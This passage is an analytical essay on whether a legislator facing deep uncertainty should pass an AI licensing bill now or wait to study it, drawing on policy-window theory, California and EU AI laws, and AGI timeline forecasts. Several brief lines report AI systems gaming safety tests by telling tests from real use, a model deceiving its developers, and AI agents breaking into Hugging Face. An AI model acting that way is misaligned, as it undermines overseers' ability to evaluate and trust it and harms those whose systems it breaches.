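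The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect the idealised self to prefer either act, or to rank them equally. DiGiovanni thinks she shouldn't give each act a precise expected value, because she would have no reason to pick that number over many others. He also thinks she shouldn't always force herself to make a best guess about which is better.

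The empirical premise is that our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for any two acts. Those consequences may depend on superintelligent machines or civilisations in space, which nobody has experience of. The possibilities people have thought of may also be a biased sample, since people notice the ones that interest them or their friends.

If all three premises are true, an impartial altruist cannot justify preferring one act to another by their total consequences. She can still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

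One objection is that unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. If the legislator discovers an unexpected danger in licensing, she should probably change her view of what else she has missed, though it is unclear by how much.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill also object that unawareness threatens precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since people can weigh possibilities against each other in both cases. DiGiovanni thinks the comparison fails because someone facing ordinary uncertainty can at least specify the outcomes she is weighing. He is less sure about his normative premise and his case against best guesses, and expects the most useful criticism to concern those. Anyone who accepts the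 deflationary view that Greaves mentioned, and settles on a probability of 52%, will reject the argument at that point.

The argument doesn't support delaying the vote, because if it is sound, the legislator can't compare the total consequences of delaying with those of voting today.

### How one value reverses the verdict

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a model of a safety research programme. He supposes that the programme matters mainly because it changes the probabilities of four kinds of long-run future. He values each future on an arbitrary scale and describes all the figures as wild guesses. Multiplying the change in each future's probability by its value gives its contribution to the total.

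| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution | Contribution if the benevolent future is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

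In both cases the programme makes a rogue AI takeover two percentage points less likely, as its supporters hope. But a future under rogue AI has some value in these figures, so preventing it helps only if the futures that replace it are good enough. With the other numbers fixed, the programme does good if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42 and harm if less. DiGiovanni considers anything from 0.2 to 2 plausible.

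Averaging over that range gives its midpoint, 1.1, and a total of −0.0032, so the programme would do slight harm. DiGiovanni rejects this averaging because he sees no reason to weight the range evenly.

Many supporters of AI safety would reject these figures, particularly the 0.7. If they valued a rogue AI future at zero, the programme would come out ahead by 0.0018, even with the benevolent future at 0.2. The example shows that researchers could learn precisely how the programme affects the risk of a takeover and still not know the sign of its overall effect. The sign also depends on what humans or machines would do with the future, which three more years of data on AI accidents wouldn't reveal. The example doesn't show that safety research is harmful.

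### The dispute over past surprises

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly with history. People trying to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising intervention look harmful, and he infers that they will discover more. During the August 2026 discussion, a reader asked for the clearest example of people who were confident of an intervention's sign, learned something new and became confident of the opposite sign.

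He gave the example of efforts to persuade people to eat less beef. These might seem clearly good for animals until one realises that people may eat chicken instead, and that it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. He thought such clear examples would be harder to find among attempts to improve the distant future, because people who work on them usually admit from the start that they are very uncertain.

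The reader replied that neither the beef example nor the early public warnings about AI had really involved a surprise. He had read about the beef problem in an essay from 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. By 2015, someone had told the reader that an AI safety organisation was doing net harm for this reason. So people already knew about these risks and had weighed them wrongly. He also thought that debates about how to do the most good had become more precise since 2016 but had raised few fundamentally new considerations.

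DiGiovanni answered that people had known about the dangers only in a general way, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific events that would follow. He counts this as unawareness too. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the history less discouraging. If the legislator's predecessors mostly misjudged dangers that somebody had already written down, she can list the known dangers of licensing and pay people to investigate them. Their study could have a fairly high q even if nobody has a new idea. Her list would probably miss the next danger, though, if the predecessors failed because of dangers that nobody had imagined.

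Another participant thought recent examples could not yet settle the matter and suggested looking back a thousand years. Chinese alchemists seeking eternal life helped discover gunpowder and could hardly have foreseen modern war. But the case is weaker as evidence about the total effect of their work, because somebody else would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually.

These examples don't show how often the verdict on an intervention changes. To estimate that, someone would have to collect many past interventions without selecting for surprising results, record what people expected at the time, and count how often the verdict later changed. Even the latest verdicts would cover only the effects seen so far.

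### Learning by acting

We may learn less by waiting than by acting, because some evidence appears only after someone tries an intervention. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses three simple models to argue this point against DiGiovanni. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and its code. dan.pandori chose the line of criticism, reviewed the work and reproduced the results.

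The first model has ten interventions with unknown values, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. At each of 500 steps, an agent picks one option and gets a noisy reading of its value. One agent has a single probability distribution over the values. Two others have a set of distributions whose averages range from −1.5 to +1.5. The cautious agent of these two tries an intervention only if its expected value is above zero under every distribution in the set. The other chooses at random among all the options it can't yet rule out.

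Over 300 runs, the agent with a single distribution gained about 661 units on average and the random chooser about 670. Always picking the best intervention would have gained about 770. The cautious agent gained nothing because its rule kept it from ever acting. Its worst estimate of each intervention starts at −1.5, and only data it gets by acting could raise that estimate. The random chooser avoids this problem because its estimates converge as it acts. After 20 trials of one intervention, the gap between its highest and lowest estimates falls from 3 to 0.5.

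In the second model, unlike the first, the agent never sees the result of its choice. It chooses once between two acts and knows nothing that favours either. Across 200,000 trials, agents that settled on a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions of this kind.

The third model is about discovering something new. An agent can stay in a familiar area and earn 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new area is favourable and pays 2 units per step. Otherwise it does 50 units of harm, once, and the agent retreats. If there are T steps, entering gains T units when the area is favourable. When it isn't, the agent loses 51, counting the unit it would have earned at home. So entering is better if

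p > 51/(T + 51).

Entering has the higher expected value only if p exceeds 0.34 with 100 steps, 0.17 with 250 steps, or 0.09 with 500 steps. Suppose the agent is so unsure that it accepts any p from 0.15 to 0.9. With 500 steps it should enter, because that whole range is above the threshold. With 250 steps, entering is better at some values in the range and worse at others. Entering is better across the whole range only if the horizon is longer than 289 steps.

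DiGiovanni pointed out in reply to dan.pandori that he had never claimed people should default to doing nothing. He also objected that nobody knows T. If the agent can't tell whether it has 250 steps or 500, it may not be able to compare the two policies after all. And in the model, a single visit reveals everything that matters, but people who explore a real problem may discover new considerations and still miss the one that determines the sign.

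The limit on the harm is just as important. In the third model, a failed experiment loses the agent 51 units however long it lives, so the possible gains always outweigh that loss if the future is long enough. If failure destroyed everything the agent could earn at home, the agent would lose T units, and entering would be better only if p were above 0.5, even with a million steps left. The model therefore supports trying interventions whose harm people can notice and stop, but not ones that might cause permanent harm.

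The agents also have beliefs that make learning unusually easy. Someone whose set of probability distributions includes some that change very little in response to evidence may need an enormous amount of data to narrow the set, and may never narrow it if there is no limit on how little the distributions can change. So even plentiful evidence doesn't always resolve deep uncertainty.

### When free evidence looks harmful

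Suspecting that there are possibilities one hasn't thought of may itself be a reason to wait. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, gives the example of Hal, who will get a new phone in six months. His mother will buy it, but she wants instructions today. If Hal is unsure only about prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each price. But if he suspects there may be a better phone he has never heard of, he can't write instructions that cover it. He may then prefer to pay for the right to decide later, even though he is free to give her any instructions he can think of.

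The legislator could likewise pass a law today that would lapse if too many small companies closed, but she can't write a clause for a danger she hasn't imagined. Piermont proves that a person who is aware of every option will always accept some plan of this kind, so someone who refuses every such plan must suspect she has overlooked something. He doesn't prove that refusing is wise. How much she would give up to delay depends on how much she thinks she might be missing, and she may discover nothing even if she suspects a great deal.

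Learning can also appear to make matters worse for someone with imprecise probabilities, who has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Good's theorem says that free evidence can't lower expected value, but that guarantee doesn't extend to her. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, and later Bradley and Steele, examined how this happens.

Suppose the legislator gives the law exactly a 50% chance of being good, with a gain of 60 if it is and a loss of 40 if it isn't. Passing it then has an expected value of +10. She also wonders whether a rival country has a secret AI project. Her evidence about that is so thin that any probability from 10% to 90% seems reasonable, and as far as she knows, whether the project exists has nothing to do with whether the law is good.

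She can now read a free report, which will show either that the law is good if the project exists and bad if it doesn't, or the reverse. Either way, her probability that the law is good will widen from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%, because it will depend on whether the project exists, which she knows almost nothing about. The expected value of passing the law will range from −30 to +50. Philosophers call this effect "dilation".

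If she judges each option by its worst expected value, she will reject the law after either report and get zero. She can foresee this, so she would give up as much as 10 units to avoid reading the report. Under maximality, the rule that Mogensen examined, she could pass the law or reject it, so she can't count on her later self to pass it.

The problem disappears if she assigns a single probability to the project's existence. At 30%, for example, one report lowers the law's chance of being good to 30% and the other raises it to 70%. She rejects the law in the first case and passes it in the second, when it is worth 30. The two reports are equally likely, so reading the report before voting is worth 15, 5 more than voting at once.

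In *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum user admits that dilation makes the case for learning less obvious, but still finds it strange that a clueless person could have no reason to become less clueless. The secret project example partly supports this. The legislator learns from the report exactly what to investigate next, and she is worse off only if she must vote before she can investigate it. She could also protect herself by deciding beforehand to pass the law unless the report makes the law's expected value negative on every probability she accepts.

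The philosopher Giacomo Molinari gave a more general answer in 2023. According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, he accepts that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise probabilities, but proposes two principles under which they would still rationally defer to their better-informed selves. On this view, people can trust what they will believe after learning without expecting to benefit in every decision they then make. The legislator can think her later view of the law will be better founded and still worry that it will be too vague to act on.

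### Learning first and then choosing

The same essay uses deference to argue that learning can be justified even under severe unawareness. A patient who can't follow the medical evidence still has a reason to choose a treatment if her doctor, who has studied the evidence, recommends it. In the same way, the legislator could defer to the better-informed people she might become after studying the question.

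The legislator doesn't know what her successors will conclude, but she may not need to. If she learns first, each successor chooses her highest-ranked option from the same set, which still includes the law. So none of them would rather have committed to the law earlier, and those who decide it is harmful are glad they didn't. The legislator can therefore foresee that they would all accept learning first, without giving any of them a probability.

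*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* sets two conditions on the learning stage. It must not remove any options, which in the model means that the retained share k must be 1, and its own effects must not outweigh the benefit of learning. A legislator who spends an evening reading the reports on her desk comes close to meeting both conditions, but a three-year delay may meet neither.

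Even when both conditions hold, the argument assumes that every successor can rank her options. The legislator who has read about the secret project can't compare passing the law with rejecting it, so even if she rejects it, she doesn't think that rejecting it is at least as good as passing it. Before she read the report, she expected to gain 10 by passing the law. Now she has no grounds for saying that she did better by reading it. The argument works only if learning leads to a state in which she can compare the options. DiGiovanni has said that such states are plausible, given far more evidence and better theories, but that reaching them seems very hard.

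The legislator also needs a reason to trust her successors. DiGiovanni imagines someone who spends her free time thinking about which interventions withstand unawareness. This draws her attention to a new strategy, and she attempts something worse than she would otherwise have done. The essay's answer is that biased successors don't count. But the legislator can't ensure that she becomes an unbiased one, and if she can't tell beforehand which kind of learning produces unbiased successors, she doesn't know whether to start.

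The successors also stop agreeing as soon as waiting has any downside. Suppose the law would keep 99% of its effect if it were passed later. A successor who finds it is good would now prefer to have passed it at once, while one who finds it is bad would still be glad she waited. To decide between them, the legislator has to judge how likely each one is and how much each stands to gain or lose, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

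She can do that without precise numbers if her ranges are narrow enough. In the earlier case, gains and losses are both 100 units and any p from 0.45 to 0.6 seems reasonable, so she can't say whether passing the law now is better than dropping it. If q is between 0.65 and 0.8, and she decides beforehand to follow the study's result, then for every combination of p and q, waiting is better than dropping the bill, and it is also better than passing the law now if k is above 0.8.

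This no longer works if q could be as low as 0.5, because the study might be worthless. At a p of 0.6, any loss from delay would then make waiting worse than voting today. So a legislator with imprecise probabilities can justify a delay that causes some loss if she has good reason to think the study will be clearly better than a coin toss. She is most likely to have such a reason when she is unsure about a known danger whose effects will appear during the wait, and least likely when she is unsure about the value of the distant future.

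## How policy windows close and reopen

Even a good study is useless to the legislator if she can no longer pass the licensing bill when the results arrive. The model includes this risk in the retained share, k, which she has so far had to guess. She could improve her guess by estimating how likely she is to lose her votes within three years and, if she does, how likely she is to regain them.

### How a window opens

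A policy window is a limited period in which a policy change is politically possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 work on the US federal government. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that a window opens only when three conditions are met at the same time: policymakers are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the people in power have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it.

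These three things develop separately and at different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem overnight, but a proposal for major change usually takes much longer, because many people have to criticise and redraft it before enough of them accept it. Experienced advocates therefore prepare their proposals early and wait for a problem to attach them to. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone manages to use them.

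The Commons Social Change Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, lists several reasons why policy windows close: a crisis passes, an important official leaves, no single proposal wins enough support, or people come to believe the problem is solved. Rushing therefore carries a risk, because a weak or misguided law can make a problem look solved and close the window for a better one.

Some policy windows reopen on a schedule. Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, quotes Zahariadis's distinction between recurrent deadlines, such as elections and budget negotiations, and episodic ones, such as those that follow a court ruling or a natural disaster. A legislator who misses this year's session can count on another next year, but if she needs a disaster to win the vote, she can't know when or whether she will get another chance.

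It is also hard to know when a window is about to close. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics have faulted studies using Kingdon's framework for failing to define and measure its main concepts consistently. So if a colleague tells the legislator that she has six months left to act, that is an experienced guess, and she should ask what it is based on.

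### Early ignorance and late control

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote his description in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

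In the model, q therefore starts low and rises, while k starts high and falls. Suppose the legislator again gives the bill a 55% chance of being good, with 100 units at stake either way. The figures for q and k below are invented.

| When she decides | Signal accuracy (q) | Retained share (k) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, without a study | – | 1.00 | 10 |
| After 1 year | 0.60 | 0.90 | 13.5 |
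| After 3 years | 0.70 | 0.60 | 15 |
| After 6 years | 0.85 | 0.30 | 12 |

In this case, she does best by deciding after three years, even though she could learn more by waiting longer and has already lost some control by then. She can avoid both acting blindly and acting too late if she learns something useful while the law can still have most of its effect.

The legislator might also be able to raise q early. As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge thought people could avoid big mistakes with a new technology by studying similar decisions about older ones. She can learn how licensing tends to go wrong from the licensing of nuclear plants or new drugs, though not what AI will do.

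AI policy's version of this problem is called the evidence dilemma. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit, observes that AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned instead that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary".

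The newer wording allows for sign uncertainty, which the older wording didn't, because a harmful law leaves people worse off than no law, while an unnecessary one wastes effort. But the change supports only limited conclusions, since the executive summary of the 2026 edition mentions only the risk of entrenching ineffective measures, and the assessment doesn't recommend any policies.

In the table, a signal that is right 70% of the time is enough to make three years of waiting worthwhile, so the legislator doesn't need conclusive evidence. But she does need evidence about whether licences would put AI in the wrong hands. Proof that AI is dangerous wouldn't show this, though it would strengthen the case for doing something.

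She also cannot assume, as Collingridge did, that her evidence will improve with time. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If this continues, some questions about AI may be easier to answer now than in three years.

### The argument from urgency

People who want a measure passed quickly often argue along these lines:

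1. The window for this measure is closing.
2. Once it closes, it will not reopen.
3. The measure is good in expectation.
4. So we should adopt it now.

The reasoning is sound if all three premises are true. If the window is certain to close before the study is finished and will never reopen, k is zero and waiting is worth nothing, so acting now is better if its expected value is positive.

In *The closing window for AI governance*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations argues that the opportunity to set up basic rules is shrinking as AI becomes more capable and more widely used. This argument is closer to Collingridge's problem than to Kingdon's. Rules become less effective as companies and their customers come to depend on a technology, but politicians may well become more interested in AI as it affects more voters. In three years, the legislator could find her bill easier to pass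 but less effective.

The two kinds of closing differ in how permanent they are. Votes that disappear after an election can return after the next one. If somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model during the wait, no later vote will get them back. People who say a window will never reopen therefore need to explain whether their claim is about politics or about the technology.

A closing window also provides no evidence that the measure is good, though it can be a reason for someone who already favours the measure to stop waiting. If the legislator thinks the licensing bill has only a 45% chance of being good, passing it has an expected value of −10 on both the first and last days of the session. When the window closes, she loses the chance to do harm with the bill as well as the chance to do good.

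Rushing may even make the bill worse, because a draft that nobody has had time to criticise is more likely to contain a loophole or a definition that covers the wrong companies. If the law would do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, each percentage point that rushing takes off p, the probability that it does good, lowers the expected value by 2 units. If p falls from 0.55 to 0.52, the expected value of passing the law now falls from 10 to 4, and at 0.50 it is zero.

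People can write and criticise a bill for years before a window opens, so a short deadline doesn't always mean a rushed draft. Slow drafting doesn't guarantee a good law either. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, yet in the same essay where it warns of a closing window, the Centre for Future Generations worries that the act may be premature and could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

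### Scarce political will and early regulation

Many advocates think AI policy lacks political will much more than it lacks research. They point out that governments and companies haven't fully adopted even well-known precautions, such as reporting serious incidents or screening orders for synthetic DNA that somebody could use to make a pathogen. Politicians rarely change their minds after one meeting, so advocates have to build support over years. Those who wait for complete evidence will start too late. On this view, further study of a measure people already understand is a way to avoid adopting it.

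This is a good argument for measures that are very likely to help. When p is 0.8 and the stakes are equal, a study with a q of 0.7 can't usefully change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for it. Incident reporting may be such a measure. Licensing is much less clearly one, since experienced people disagree about whether it would do more good than harm. Political will makes both good and bad laws easier to pass, so a shortage of it gives the legislator no reason to be more confident in her bill.

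Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that advocates moved too soon. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened a policy window before most of the harms they wanted to regulate had appeared. They had to describe future dangers vividly to win support for strict rules, and they lost credibility when some of those dangers didn't appear when predicted. Leicht's example is AI that helps people make biological weapons. Some officials came to see this risk as more urgent than the evidence justified, and later evidence suggested that the systems of the day posed only a limited risk.

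He adds that it is hard to win support for a law against future harms, because companies face the paperwork at once while nobody's life noticeably improves for years. The early campaigns also created organised opponents who now know each other and have practised their arguments. He thinks advocates should have concentrated on building expert government bodies, such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Those bodies attracted less opposition and could have advised on stricter laws when the next window opened.

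Leicht's advice depends on another window opening. He grants that his case is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, with no smaller incidents first to alert people. He says anyone who believed that 2023 and 2024 were the only chance should have pushed harder. So he and the advocates of speed disagree partly about how likely a closed window is to reopen, and there is some evidence on that question.

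### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his objections was that its focus on the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

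Two months later, Leicht listed the bill as a failure that had left behind a "galvanized opposition". He expected its opponents to return better organised as soon as anyone tried again.

Wiener tried again, and Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who reveal dangers. It doesn't require annual audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

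People learned several things between the two bills. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), built directly on the international assessment and its account of the evidence dilemma. The group supported more disclosure, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, all of which appear in SB 53. Companies were also showing that they could do some of what the law would require. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

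Most of this evidence was about which rules were practical and could win the governor's signature. The stricter rules in SB 1047 were never tried, so nobody learned whether they would have done more good than harm. SB 53 didn't settle Newsom's complaint about size either, since it also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

Still, the case is evidence that a lost vote isn't always final. It also suggests that Leicht was partly right, because the second law required much less of companies. California had some advantages that other places may lack, including annual sessions, a determined sponsor and a governor who had said he wanted a better bill, so we can't infer from this one success how often windows reopen elsewhere.

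### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but many of its duties were to begin later. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. Similar rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need to comply weren't ready. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the resulting law had entered into force. The law moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

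This kind of waiting is less risky than a veto. The duties are already law and will begin on the new dates unless the EU changes them again, so nobody has to win a new majority to adopt them. The legislator could similarly pass the licensing bill with a later start date, though she would then need the votes to cancel it if the study went badly.

The extra time may improve the standards, which would make the rules more likely to work as intended. But the EU learns little from the delay about whether the rules do more good than harm, because companies don't yet have to follow them. It could have observed their effects by applying them to a few uses on the original date.

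The postponement also shows that passing a policy while a window is open doesn't make it permanent. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend, but the EU delayed an important part of it about eight months after the Commission proposed doing so. The EU might not be able to tighten the act as quickly, because industry welcomes delays and resists new duties. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

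### Attempts to override the states

A state legislator can also lose her window if Congress pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

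In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override many of those laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is much like SB 53. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

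While these attempts were failing, two states passed laws that Congress could study before deciding on a national rule. Learning much from them will take time. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and its first months could show whether companies publish what the law requires, but little about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

The threat of pre-emption gives the legislator a reason to hurry only if Congress is likely to spare state laws already in force, or if an early state law would influence what Congress decides. The House's ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws they had already passed, so she would have gained nothing by passing hers first. If there is a 40% chance that Congress will cancel the licensing law no matter when she passes it, the value of acting now falls from 10 to 6, but the value of waiting falls by the same proportion, so the better option stays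 the same.

### What a second chance is worth

The legislator can now replace her guess about k with two estimates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that her window will still be open in three years. If it closes, there is a 30% chance that it will reopen in time for her to use what she has learned. Assuming that the law would then do as much as it would today,

k = 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.51.

In the main example, with p at 0.55 and q at 0.7, waiting is better whenever k is above 0.4. Waiting is worth 12.75 here, compared with 10 for voting now, even though the window will probably close. If the window could never reopen, k would be only 0.3, waiting would be worth 7.5, and she should vote at once. Waiting breaks even when the chance of reopening is only about 14%. So the claim that a window will never reopen needs its own evidence, beyond a warning that it will probably close.

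But she may get a weaker law the second time, as California did. If the reopened window allows a law with only half the effect, good or bad, k falls to about 0.405 and the advantage of waiting almost disappears. Anything the law would have achieved in the meantime lowers k further. So she should ask her colleagues both how likely they are to get a second attempt and how much of the bill would survive it.

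### Whether incidents reopen windows

Frightening events can revive bills that seemed dead. In 1933 supporters of stricter food and drug laws introduced a bill in the US Congress, where it stalled for years. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children. Congress passed the bill the next year, with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it.

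Cairney and Zahariadis report Kingdon's view that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a concern that people already have. This is a problem for AI because many warning signs are technical. When researchers find that a model deceived its developers during a test, experts may argue over what the result means until everyone else loses interest. Politicians may also respond only to the danger they just saw. A cyberattack by an AI system could lead to a cybersecurity law that does nothing about biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

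A recent case shows how uncertain the political response to an incident can be. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Senate investigation followed, as did new calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. Politicians were paying attention, but less than three months after the attack it was too early to say whether they would pass a law.

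If an incident opens a policy window, the law that passes may be bad. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on one of the act's sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the act didn't permit this and Congress ended the programme. The Justice Department had wanted some of the act's powers for years, so a proposal prepared in advance isn't necessarily a good one. Frightened politicians are likely to pass whatever is ready, which is a reason to examine the available drafts before an incident occurs.

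Incidents might make the legislator's bill easier to pass when it would be good than when it would be bad. If licensing is good mainly because AI is dangerous, incidents are more likely in the cases where she would want the law. Suppose a closed window has a 50% chance of reopening if the law is good but only a 10% chance if it is bad. Waiting is then worth about 20, compared with 12.75 if the chance were 30% in both cases.

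Fear could also have the opposite effect, because an incident might give officials a pretext to take control of AI companies. The licences would then be easiest to pass when somebody is most likely to abuse them. If the two percentages are reversed, waiting is worth only about 5.5, and she should vote now. The overall chance of reopening is close to 30% in both examples, so she needs more than an estimate of that chance to decide whether to wait.

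She also can't choose how serious the incident will be. The poisoned medicine killed about 100 people, and Congress could still prevent the next case. An AI incident large enough to change votes might do much more damage, and if it were the catastrophe that licensing was meant to prevent, the window would reopen too late to prevent it.

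## What short timelines change

Even if the legislator could pass her bill in any year, she might wait too long, because AI might become so capable that a licensing law could no longer change what happens. How much she gives up by waiting three years therefore depends on how soon she expects AI to become that capable.

People in AI safety call such an expectation a timeline. It is a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote only its median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For example, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on a public forecasting site. In August 2025, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance that such a system would appear by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Someone who saw only the median would have missed the one in four chance that the system would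 appear after June 2030, more than three years later.

The legislator needs to know her law's deadline, the last date on which it could still affect the outcome. That may not be the date when general AI arrives. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, an essay from November 2026, distinguishes the date when AI gains a particular ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can't in practice change the result.

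Her deadline could come before general AI. A licensing law controls who may train large models, so it may come too late if an unsupervised company has already trained a dangerous one or a thief has copied it. The deadline could come later for other measures. Bostrom (2026) argues in a working paper that, on many assumptions, the best plan is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. If developers did pause then, a law about deployment could still matter.

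### How far apart the forecasts are

The shortest of the prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the group's latest figures. The longest come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus's forecasts fall in between.

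| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
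| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | First general AI | None | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Same as above | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |

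These forecasts are for different events. An AI that does AI research better than anybody might still be bad at accounting, so the first event in the table could come well before the last. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour test in which human judges ask difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another site.

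These forecasts also depend on conditions. The institute's experts gave a median chance of 80% that AGI (artificial general intelligence), as they defined it, would arrive before 2100. Counting the other 20%, their chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible, so a legislator who thinks governments or companies may slow it down should expect later dates.

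The AI Futures figures are also the only ones in the table that take account of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They warn that they published in a hurry and may have made errors, but doubt that these undermine the main conclusion.

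*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from the same month, disputes forecasts of this kind. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that, in messy real work, AI can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. It uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, while the AI Futures update relies heavily on Anthropic, so each could be right about the companies it describes. *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

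Forecasts also change quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. In November, Eli Lifland's median for the automated researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. But Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. The site's estimate for its general AI question was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July. A legislator who plans around any of these dates should expect to revise that date before a three-year study ends.

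### From a median to a retained share

To turn a timeline into k, the retained share, suppose that the deadline is equally likely to arrive in each year if it hasn't arrived already. Suppose also that the law would keep its full effect until then and have none afterwards. If the median is m years away, the share left after a wait of t years is

k = 0.5^(t/m).

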